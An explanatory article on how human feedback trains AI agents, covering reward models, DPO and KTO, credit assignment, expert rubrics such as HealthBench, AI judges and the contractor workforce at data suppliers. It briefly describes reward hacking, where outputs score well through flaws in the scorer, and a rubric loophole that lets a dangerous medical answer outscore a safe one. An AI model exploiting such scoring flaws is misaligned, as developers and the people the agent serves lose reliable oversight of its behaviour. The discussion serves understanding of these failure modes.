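# Human feedback in the training of AI agents: what contributors supply, how the process can be manipulated or skewed, and how it can be checked

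## How human feedback changes what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a search, opening a file, executing code or sending a message, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Human feedback consists of the judgements, examples and corrections that people supply and developers use to train such a model. The people who supply it are contributors. Companies pay annotators to rate, compare or label outputs, and engage domain experts, such as physicians and lawyers, for their professional knowledge. Many other contributors are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up icon.

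An agent's raw ability comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. A model with only that training does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. This further training is called post-training, and it is the stage that uses human feedback.

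When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correct answers without anyone's opinion. Much of what people ask of agents can't be checked this way. Nobody has a formula for a tactful email or a sensible amount of research, but a person comparing two attempts can usually pick the better one. Picking is also far easier than writing a good answer from scratch, which Lambert counts among the main reasons the method works.

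### One judgement, from the screen to the model

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer its customers. The agent has tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending messages. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. Another program executes the request and adds the result to the model's text. The model then continues from there, calling more tools if needed. The full sequence of steps, including the tool calls and their results, is called a trajectory.

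A customer writes that the shop charged her twice. The developer runs the agent on this message twice, producing two trajectories. In A, the agent looks up the order, finds both charges, refunds one and tells the customer. In B, it refunds the money immediately without checking the order. An annotator reads the two side by side and chooses A.

The developer now has a preference comparison, which consists of the customer's message, the chosen output and the rejected one. It does not include the annotator's reason unless the screen had a box for notes and someone later uses them. This comparison joins tens of thousands of others as training data for a reward model, a second model that only scores outputs. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the chosen output's score relative to the rejected one's. The agent then makes new attempts at many tasks, the reward model scores the attempts,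 and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The annotator's click affects the agent only through the pattern it forms with other clicks, since nobody writes the rule "check the order before refunding". The agent can therefore apply the pattern to cases the annotator didn't have in mind. For example, if the next customer complains about a late parcel, the agent may look up that order first as well.

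### What each form of feedback carries

A demonstration is an example of good work that the model learns to imitate token by token. It is the most detailed form of feedback because it specifies a whole output. However, it shows one acceptable way to do the task and no unacceptable ones, so the model gets no direct information about what to avoid or which details of the example mattered.

A preference comparison records only a binary choice, but that choice contrasts one output with another. The preferred output may still be wrong, only less wrong than the alternative. Many interfaces ask annotators to grade the difference as well. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's models, used 40,000 pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset, in which annotators marked each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Training does not always use the full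 grading. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie but, as Lambert notes, reduced the answers to a binary signal for training the reward model.

Contributors who give scores rate one output at a time, say from 1 to 5. Scores can also separate qualities that a comparison combines. HelpSteer2, another dataset in the *Nemotron-Cascade* mixture, has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. However, people may use the scale differently, so one person may give a 4 where another would give a 3. Developers often convert scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one.

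A rubric is a weighted list of criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents that write research reports, has a language model mark each criterion from 0 to 4, rescales the marks to run from 0 to 1, and takes the weighted average:

reward = (sum of weight × mark) / (sum of weights)

For the refund task, a rubric might give weight 5 to confirming the duplicate charge before paying, 3 to refunding the money, and 2 to telling the customer when it will arrive. If trajectory A confirms the charge and refunds it in full but omits the date, it earns (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. If B refunds the money without checking and mentions the date, it earns 0.5. Language models write many of these rubrics, and domain experts write them where the criteria depend on professional knowledge. A model usually does the grading too, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies a drawback of the approach,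 which is that it depends strongly on the quality of the grader.

Step-by-step corrections apply to individual points in a trajectory. An annotator can mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a process reward model learns to predict those marks. Another method is to stop at a decision and give a better alternative. *Thomson* (2026) cuts completed research trajectories at "pivotal decision points" and stores everything before each point, along with a chosen and a rejected continuation. A typical correction is to call the search tool before answering. Such corrections are much more precise than a verdict on the whole trajectory, but they are also much more work for a person to produce, because someone has to read up to that point and understand the situation there.

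Users' votes are the form of feedback that carries the least information. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) represents each vote as a prompt, a response and a value of 1 or −1, with no second response for comparison and no reason for the vote. However, votes cost almost nothing to collect, and the voter also wrote the prompt, which is often not true of a paid annotator.

### The reward model

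Most explanations of reward models start from the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each output a hidden score r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of −2 gives about 12%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score on its own means very little.

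To build a reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs one number, r. They then train it to minimise −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. The loss for a pair is large when the model ranks the two responses the wrong way round and close to zero when it ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

Now let 100 annotators compare the two refund trajectories, with 70 preferring A and 30 preferring B, perhaps because B was quicker. The best fit is the gap at which the predicted probability equals the observed share, so sigmoid(gap) = 0.7. Solving for the gap gives

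r(A) − r(B) = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85

If ten of the seventy clicks had gone the other way, by accident or by design, the gap would be ln(60/40), or about 0.41, less than half as large. Real datasets rarely contain a hundred judgements of one pair. There are usually only one or a few, so the reward model estimates the gap from similar pairs. A single odd judgement therefore generally matters less than this arithmetic suggests, but a consistent slant across many similar pairs matters just as much.

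### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the agent to maximise

average reward − β × KL(agent, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without the penalty, an agent trained to maximise the reward model's score tends to find outputs that score well but that people do not rate highly. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a large β keeps the agent close to the starting model.

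This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The ideal agent gives each output its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), with everything then rescaled to add up to one. For two options, training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). The gap of 0.85 has these effects:

| β | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share, from 50% at the start | A's share, from 10% at the start |
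|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

If β is 1 and the agent starts out equally likely to check the order first or not, it ends up checking first in 70% of cases, which happens to match the split among the annotators. With β at 0.1, it almost always checks first. The human data is the same in every row, so the developer's choice of β, in which contributors have no say, can turn a moderate majority into a near-certain habit. Actual training runs stop short of the ideal solution, so the table shows the direction and rough size of the effect but can't predict how a particular model will behave.

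### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dates from 2023 and runs the same mathematics backwards. If the ideal agent's probabilities follow from the rewards, then the rewards can be read off from the probabilities:

reward = β × ln(agent's probability / starting model's probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains contains only the agent and its starting model, and the developer can fit the agent to the comparisons directly by minimising

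−ln sigmoid(β × [ln(agent/start) for the chosen output − ln(agent/start) for the rejected output])

Each update raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the agent ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the refund example, a perfect fit to the 70/30 split produces the same shares as in the table. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less computation, but it uses a fixed set of outputs, so the agent never gets a score for trying something new. Lambert observes that reinforcement learning keeps winning out over such methods despite the extra computation.

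DPO still needs pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), whose name refers to two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, does not. It can therefore use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as they are. In the version that Hilel and colleagues use, the quantity to minimise is the average of

1 − sigmoid(f × β × [ln(agent/start) − baseline])

where f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and the baseline is the agent's overall drift from its starting model on that prompt. An upvote pushes the probability of the response up by more than the general drift, and a downvote pushes it below. No human ever compared the response with another one. The baseline takes the place of the missing alternative.

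### From Atari games to the pipelines of 2026

Researchers used human feedback to train agents before they used it to train chatbots. In an early system, TAMER, people scored an agent's actions as it performed them. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people choose between short clips of agents playing Atari games, and trained a reward model on the choices. From 2019 onwards, other researchers applied the method to language models. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with the recipe that became standard. It had three stages, all small by today's standards: about 10,000 demonstrations, a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. OpenAI trained ChatGPT using the same plan.

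Pipelines in 2026 have many more parts. According to Lambert, a common design starts with general training on examples, then trains specialist models for different skills, and finally distills them into one model, which learns to match the specialists' predictions on its own attempts. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten each. Not all laboratories follow this design, and the makers of the leading closed models publish few details.

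In the specialist design, one teacher model can be devoted to human preferences. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher" that NVIDIA trained mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly on newly collected preference data. The reward model compares each of the teacher's responses with one fixed response from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B-it, and the reward is the mean of scores on separate rubrics. Annotators' preferences therefore influence the agent that people use through the reward model and then the teacher.

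Many developers have also replaced the plain Bradley–Terry scorer with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models handled unfamiliar material better and so were less open to reward hacking, in which outputs earn a high score through a flaw in the scoring. Generative reward models are still trained on people's choices. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses HelpSteer3 and votes from Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, along with some synthetic safety data.

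Human feedback is only one of the signals used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning on a weighted set of rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and more. Models now write most demonstrations, but the split between humans and models is less settled for preference data. In academic tests, judgements from AI models do about as well as human ones, yet according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. They would probably not keep paying for it if the academic result held everywhere.

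### Which step earned the rating?

The mathematics so far gives each output a single score, which is reasonable for a paragraph of text. But an agent's trajectory may run from ten to over a hundred turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the only feedback is a verdict at the end, the training method has to divide the credit or blame among the agent's actions. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

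The crudest way to divide a rating among an agent's steps is to give each step the same share, and widely used algorithms do this. Suppose an agent handling a refund opens the wrong customer's order at turn 3, then carries out thirty more steps competently. The annotator rejects the result, and training discourages every step equally, including the competent ones. Conversely, if the agent skips a check and the result still turns out well, a good rating makes it more likely to skip the check again. Some of this averages out over many trajectories, because careful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But the averaging needs a lot of data, and long trajectories with human ratings are expensive to collect.

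Comparing individual steps shows more precisely which actions helped, but the estimates are noisier than a verdict on the whole trajectory. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines the two in proportions that vary from step to step. On two standard agent tests, this method had the highest average success rate of those compared. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) applies rubrics to each action, for instance to whether a tool call was accurate and whether the turn added useful information. During training, the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%, and the overall score on the developers' own validation tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. These latter results are for one small model on relatively easy tasks with short trajectories, where it is least difficult to tell which steps mattered.

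Zhang proves that the text of trajectories and their outcomes can be insufficient to determine whether a step helped or hurt, however carefully the records are analyzed. The proof constructs two situations that produce identical logs, although the action improved the expected outcome in one and worsened it in the other, because the outcome depended on something the log did not contain. Telling them apart would require restoring the exact state before the step, trying a different action, and seeing what happens. Similarly, a contributor who reads a trajectory afterwards can spot a step that looks wrong, but often cannot tell whether it changed anything.

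### Where a person can influence the result

People make several other decisions in training an agent besides giving judgements. These are easier to overlook, and some affect far more data than any single judgement does.

- The prompt. Training mostly changes behaviour on tasks that resemble the training tasks, so whoever writes the prompts decides which behaviour is open to change. Users do this as well as staff.
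- The output. A person who writes a demonstration controls every word of it. In a comparison the model normally writes the candidates, and the developer decides which ones appear together. A mediocre answer looks good beside a bad one.
- The label. This is the choice, score or vote itself, and it is the part that a contributor controls most directly. A label flip, in which the worse output goes down as the better one, leaves a record that looks like any other.
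- The rubric. Its author decides what counts and how much. If checking the charge had weight 1 in the refund example and giving the date had weight 6, trajectory B would beat A by 0.9 to 0.4, with no change in anybody's reading of the two.
- The instructions. Developers and data suppliers (companies that recruit and manage contributors) agree on long documents that tell annotators how to treat awkward cases. A sentence there about whether speed outranks caution can move thousands of labels in the same direction.
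- The selection of data. Someone decides which contributors to hire, which batches to discard and how much weight each source gets. Lambert describes contracts with weekly deliveries in which the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches. Some filters have nothing to do with quality: of the Arena votes, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used only a "commercially-friendly subset".

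## What domain experts supply that automatic checks and AI judges cannot

An agent that writes software can generate much of its own feedback, because a program can test every attempt. This also works in mathematics when the agent writes proofs in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. People still have to choose the problems and make sure the tests check the right thing, but they don't have to read the attempts.

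Most office work has no automatic test of whether it was done well. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and film editing, to measure how well models from OpenAI and other companies do professional work. One task is to write a reservations procedure for the concierges of a private golf club in Hawaii, using two Word documents. A program can check that the agent delivered a PDF with screenshots in it, but it takes professional judgement to tell whether a new concierge could follow the procedure.

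The boundary between the two kinds of task can move. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three experts decide whether coding agents had met 365 written requirements across 55 AI development tasks. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts, partly because they overlooked details such as an error message that pointed to a small but serious bug. The first round took them about 58 hours, and reaching a consensus through discussion took another 28.5. A language model acting as judge matched the consensus about 70% of the time, and an agent that could open and explore the files matched it about 90% of the time. Much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant facts, which an agent with tools can do.

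Better fact-finding doesn't help when the standard is missing. Brendan Foody, who runs the data supplier Mercor, gave law as an example in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025. In many areas of law, he said, the right approach "is not written down or codified" and exists mostly in experts' heads. A model can only learn it from data those experts produce.

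### Turning professional habits into training data

Expert feedback has become a large business. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than US$4 million a day, or about $130 each. Foody considers ways of measuring success more valuable than text for a model to read, because with a measure, a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from every score.

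Demonstrations belong to the first kind. For example, an accountant might reconcile two ledgers while software records every search, formula and check. The recording shows steps that the finished spreadsheet does not, such as comparing the totals with last year's before starting.

When experts correct a failed trajectory, their professional knowledge matters most in finding the point where it went wrong. A lawyer checking an agent's contract review may notice that the agent has been reading an outdated draft since its second step. A lay annotator would probably see that the conclusion was bad but find nothing wrong with the thirty steps that led to it.

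Experts can also help build a simulated workplace. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes one called PhysicianBench, in which agents work on 100 cases from 21 medical specialties. An agent receives a clinical instruction and must retrieve information from an isolated health-record system, take the required actions and document them. The test has 670 checkpoints. Programs check the state of the record, such as whether it contains the right order, and rubrics cover the reasoning and documentation. Building such an environment takes a lot of work, but agents can then practise in it as often as the developer likes.

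Rubrics are the most common way to put an expert's standards into words, but experts may find it hard to state those standards in the abstract. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI gets around this. Interviewers show senior experts actual AI outputs and ask what they noticed, what they would compare it with, and what would have changed their minds. Staff turn the answers into draft standards. Other experts then apply the draft independently, and where they keep disagreeing, the team treats the wording as a likely cause and revises it. Once the standards are fixed, engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the experts' labels.

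Foody's interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that for Kant, taste was what no rubric could capture. Foody answered that people with taste can choose between pairs of outputs until the model learns the pattern. That works, but it brings back the weakness of preference comparisons, which don't record why someone preferred one output to the other.

### A rubric for one medical question

The best-known expert rubrics are those of HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and negative points mark things an answer should not do. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula:

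score = (sum of points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive points available)

Here is an invented rubric of the same type. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has a sore back and asks whether they can take ibuprofen. The combination can cause serious bleeding. Answer A tells the patient not to take ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol instead, after checking with the pharmacist. Answer B is longer. It warns about the bleeding risk, gives the same advice about paracetamol and describes the emergency signs, but adds that one or two ibuprofen tablets should be fine.

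| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises the patient not to take ibuprofen | 10 | met | not met |
| Suggests paracetamol, after checking with a pharmacist or doctor | 6 | met | met |
| Names signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 5 | not met | met |
| Asks about back symptoms that need urgent care, such as numbness | 4 | not met | met |
| States or implies that a small dose of ibuprofen is safe | −8 | not met | met |

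The positive points add up to 25. A scores 16/25 = 0.64, and B scores (6 + 5 + 4 − 8)/25 = 0.28.

Suppose the first criterion instead read "Mentions that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding". A physician in a hurry could easily write this and mean the same thing. A would still meet the criterion, but so would B. B's score would rise to 17/25 = 0.68, putting the dangerous answer ahead of A. An agent trained on this rubric would learn to warn about bleeding and then give permission anyway.

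The loophole exists partly because points for thoroughness can make up for a dangerous mistake. *ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory for this reason, and uses thresholds in its own test for Chinese medicine. PhysicianBench is also stricter, since a run succeeds only if it passes both the programs' checks and the rubric. Length is another loophole, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. The successor test, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its scores for length.

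### How closely AI judges match experts

HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, too many for doctors to apply to every new model, so it depends on an AI grader, GPT-4.1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that the grader agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on a sample of the 60,896 physician grades that come with the test. The grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.707, almost exactly OpenAI's original 0.709. This measure averages performance on the "met" and "not met" verdicts, and random guessing would give about 0.5. A score of 0.7 is a modest level of agreement, and by OpenAI's account doctors do not agree with each other much better.

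GDPval compares people and machines more directly. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years in their occupation, and an average of 14. Some wrote tasks based on their real work. Others in the same occupation then ranked two or more deliverables without knowing who or what had produced them. For a subset of 220 tasks, the researchers also trained an automatic grader. They scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the professional's was, and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two verdicts. Agreement was 71% between human experts and 66% between the automatic grader and the experts.

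The five-point gap is larger than it sounds, because two graders who chose between win and loss at random would agree 50% of the time. The experts' agreement was 21 points above chance and the automatic grader's was 16, so on that reading the grader captured about three quarters of what the experts achieved beyond chance. It also agreed less well with the experts on work from capable OpenAI models. The grader was based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect the result with earlier evidence that models favour their own outputs. Such a bias would be a problem for a developer that wants to use its own model as the grader in training.

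An expert took 109 minutes on average to review a deliverable for the first time, at a cost of about $86 in wages, compared with about 404 minutes to do the task from scratch.

Both of these graders had expert standards or judgements to follow, and AI judges do worse without them. *iRULER* (2026) compares an AI judge's essay scores with those of two university writing tutors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the AI's scores reached 0.76 without a rubric and 0.88 with one.

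Goldfarb and colleagues report a much larger difference. They asked AI judges to identify bad sources in news answers. The judge that used the experts' standards scored 0.79 for agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote their own rubrics from a short description of the task, and the resulting judges scored 0.03 and 0.30. Forum AI's business is building such judges, and the comparison favours its method. The experts had their own definition of a bad source, which included state-controlled outlets and publications writing outside their core competence, and the coding agents had no labelled examples to infer it from. The low scores mainly show that a capable model can't guess a panel's definitions. Even the judge that used the experts' standards had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts on the sourcing of whole answers.

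### Can written principles replace the labels?

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the best-known method for doing without most human labels. Researchers wrote a list of principles, and the model used them to criticise and revise its own answers and then to compare pairs of answers. Those comparisons replaced human labels for harmlessness in training the reward model, although people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why its model Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

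There is a good case for this approach because developers can inspect a written principle in a way that they cannot inspect forty thousand clicks. If they find a bad sentence, they can change it and generate new labels the same day. Models can also write the detailed rubrics. In *RubricHub* (2026), a model scored 62.1 on HealthBench after training on the paper's own machine-made rubrics and 47.7 after training on an earlier open collection.

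However, physicians wrote the criteria behind both scores. Without those criteria, nobody would have known that the new rubrics were better for medicine. Similar expert rubrics now exist for law, finance, consulting and physics, and *Rubricon* (2026) also uses them to test whether machine-written rubrics rank answers the way the experts' rubrics do.

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of machine-written rubrics. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, and other models wrote a rubric for each question. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers, changing as little as possible, until they met every machine-written criterion. If those criteria captured what doctors want, the edited answers should also have met more of the doctors' criteria. The edited answers showed no improvement on the doctors' criteria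 with rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, and a small improvement with rubrics from Opus-5, a leading closed model. Editing answers to fail the machine-written criteria substantially lowered their scores on the doctors' criteria.

Machine-written rubrics therefore seem useful for detecting that a strong model has got worse, but much less useful as a target for improving it. The gains in *RubricHub* are hard to reconcile with this unless the model's initial strength matters. A weaker model makes many ordinary mistakes that another model can list. GPT-5.6-Terra presumably makes few of those, leaving the problems that physicians identify and machine-written rubrics omit. In *RubricRAG* (2026), machine-written rubrics similarly captured some of the general intent of human ones but missed the fine-grained clinical criteria.

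When AI supplies the feedback, people still choose the principles and check the judges, but a few dozen can do this work, whereas labelling employed thousands. Each of them also has more influence than any annotator had. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different targets for their judge.

### The shrinking set of tasks that experts do better

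With the models of September 2024, doctors could still improve HealthBench answers by editing them. By April 2025, as The Decoder reported, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians without any help. HealthBench Professional, which followed in 2026, consists of 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

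| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |

OpenAI made both the test and the winning product, and a rubric score does not measure how patients would fare. But about a third of the cases came from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have favored the physicians over the models.

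Scores on GDPval have risen even faster. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. An update to *GDPval* put the top model at roughly 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw that a strong model's work might one day replace the professional's as the standard of comparison. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* already ranks models by Elo, a chess rating based on results against other players. In November 2026, its top three entries were within ten points of one another, with margins of error of about 25 points.

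But GDPval leaves out much of what professionals do. Its tasks come with full instructions and exclude work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. *EuroExec* (2026), which used 413 questions about decisions that European executives face, found that in August leading models still fell short of expert judgement. Repeating that study for newer models would mean getting the same busy people back, so the finding may go out of date unnoticed.

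### When experts can't find the mistakes

As models improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to find, and experts already seem to miss many of them. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and had experts review them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. Patwardhan and colleagues found something similar when they showed other professionals the GPT-5 work that a first expert had judged worse than a human's. In about 23% of ratings, the second expert preferred the model's work.

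Neither study followed the same experts through several generations of models, so neither measured a decline. But at the rates in *EduPanel*, a smaller share of experts' corrections would be right as models improved, even if the experts' own accuracy stayed the same. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs contain an error. Experts would correctly flag 8.8% of all outputs and wrongly flag 8%, so about half of their corrections would be right. If a better model made errors in only 2% of its outputs, they would correctly flag 0.9% and wrongly flag 9.8%. Only one correction in twelve would be right, and training on these corrections would probably do harm.

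*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds a reason to expect experts to get worse at finding errors too. Training on flawed human supervision removes the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors are ones that later reviewers are also likely to miss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing agents' outputs is already unreliable and that people need to supervise the work as it happens. In October 2025, Foody expected that within two or three years the legal scholar Cass Sunstein might need a week to find a mistake in a model's answers. Cowen guessed that models would reach that point in closer to six months. Foody sells expert labour, so the longer estimate suits Mercor, but both expected it to happen.

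If this is right, demonstrations will lose their value before other kinds of expert feedback. An agent that learned to imitate the physicians in HealthBench Professional perfectly would score about 43.7, and GPT-5.4 already scores higher. Preference comparisons and corrections should stay useful somewhat longer, because recognizing the better of two answers is easier than writing one, but they stop working once the expert can't tell which answer is better.

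Rubrics should outlast both, since an expert can specify what an answer needs without being able to write the best answer. In HealthBench Professional, the model's answers scored higher than physicians' answers on rubrics that physicians wrote. Once models meet all of a rubric's criteria, experts have to find harder cases. Simulated workplaces may stay useful longest where a program can check the outcome, such as whether an order is in the patient's record, because nobody has to spot errors. They need experts again whenever professional standards change which order is correct.

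For most jobs, nobody can yet tell how far along this process is. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public or in-house tests of agents to the tasks of 923 occupations, and estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that these tests barely cover or don't cover at all. Mercor has an interest in selling new tests, and it calls the figure provisional because a longer list of tests would lower it. In its data, the tests cover lawyers' work heavily but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks.

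## Who does the work: vetting, resold accounts and breaches at data suppliers

The large AI developers buy much of their human feedback from data suppliers and rely on them to check who the contributors are. A developer can read every judgement it receives, but usually has only the supplier's word for who made each one.

Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of these contributors for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. One was Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who answered a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link took her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer asked about her résumé. Mercor then had her sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, which other workers reviewed. Managers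 referred to the developer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training.

This secrecy is standard. Contributors who identify the client are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. The rule protects developers' plans, but it also means a contributor who thinks the instructions are wrong can tell only the supplier.

The workforce is large and hard to count. Mercor has 30,000 contractors and revenue of about $1 billion a year, according to Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site. Scale AI, which recruits through a platform called Outlier, claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Its competitor Surge AI recruits through a platform called DataAnnotation. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, began matching its users with this work in 2025.

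Suppliers advertise far more work than they have. Arends and Cleary, reporting for Africa Uncensored, found over 42,000 Outlier jobs on LinkedIn on one day in May 2025. They also collected 5,770 advertisements that another platform, Mindrift, posted over four months, with only 238 different titles among them. Many people who signed up waited weeks or months for a task. Mindrift says on its website that if a client asks for 50 cybersecurity experts, the company will already have found and vetted them. A big pool therefore helps a supplier win contracts, but the client can learn little from its size about who will do the work.

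Experts do not always get expert work. Scale AI recruited specialists in medicine, physics and economics for Outlier, but Down (2026) reports in *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that the company paid tens of thousands of people for tasks such as combing through Instagram accounts and transcribing the soundtracks of pornography.

### Pay, pauses and sudden changes

Some professionals earn hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), and Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Most data workers earn much less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were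 paid for such time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.75 for each hour at the computer.

Pay rates can also fall during a project. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project in November 2025. It then invited them to do the same work on a renamed project for $16 an hour. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reports that Outlier's contractors also complained of pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding sessions and less work.

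Part of the instability comes from how developers use the data. Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a supplier. The supplier's chemists produce a batch and then stop while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. The developer may then send new instructions that make each task slower. The supplier has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. Or the developer may want only organic chemists, and everyone else loses the work.

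Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that this kind of contract work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Surge AI's contributors often get no notice and log in to find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death".

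The people who finish a dataset may therefore not be the people who started it, and the later workers may have had less time for each task. A developer that checks only the first batch carefully could miss the change.

### What a check at sign-up establishes

Mercor's AI interview is a structured video assessment of about 20 minutes, according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors. Outlier asks for a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. Such checks can establish that a real person opened an account, and perhaps that the person has the right qualifications, but not who will be using the account a month later.

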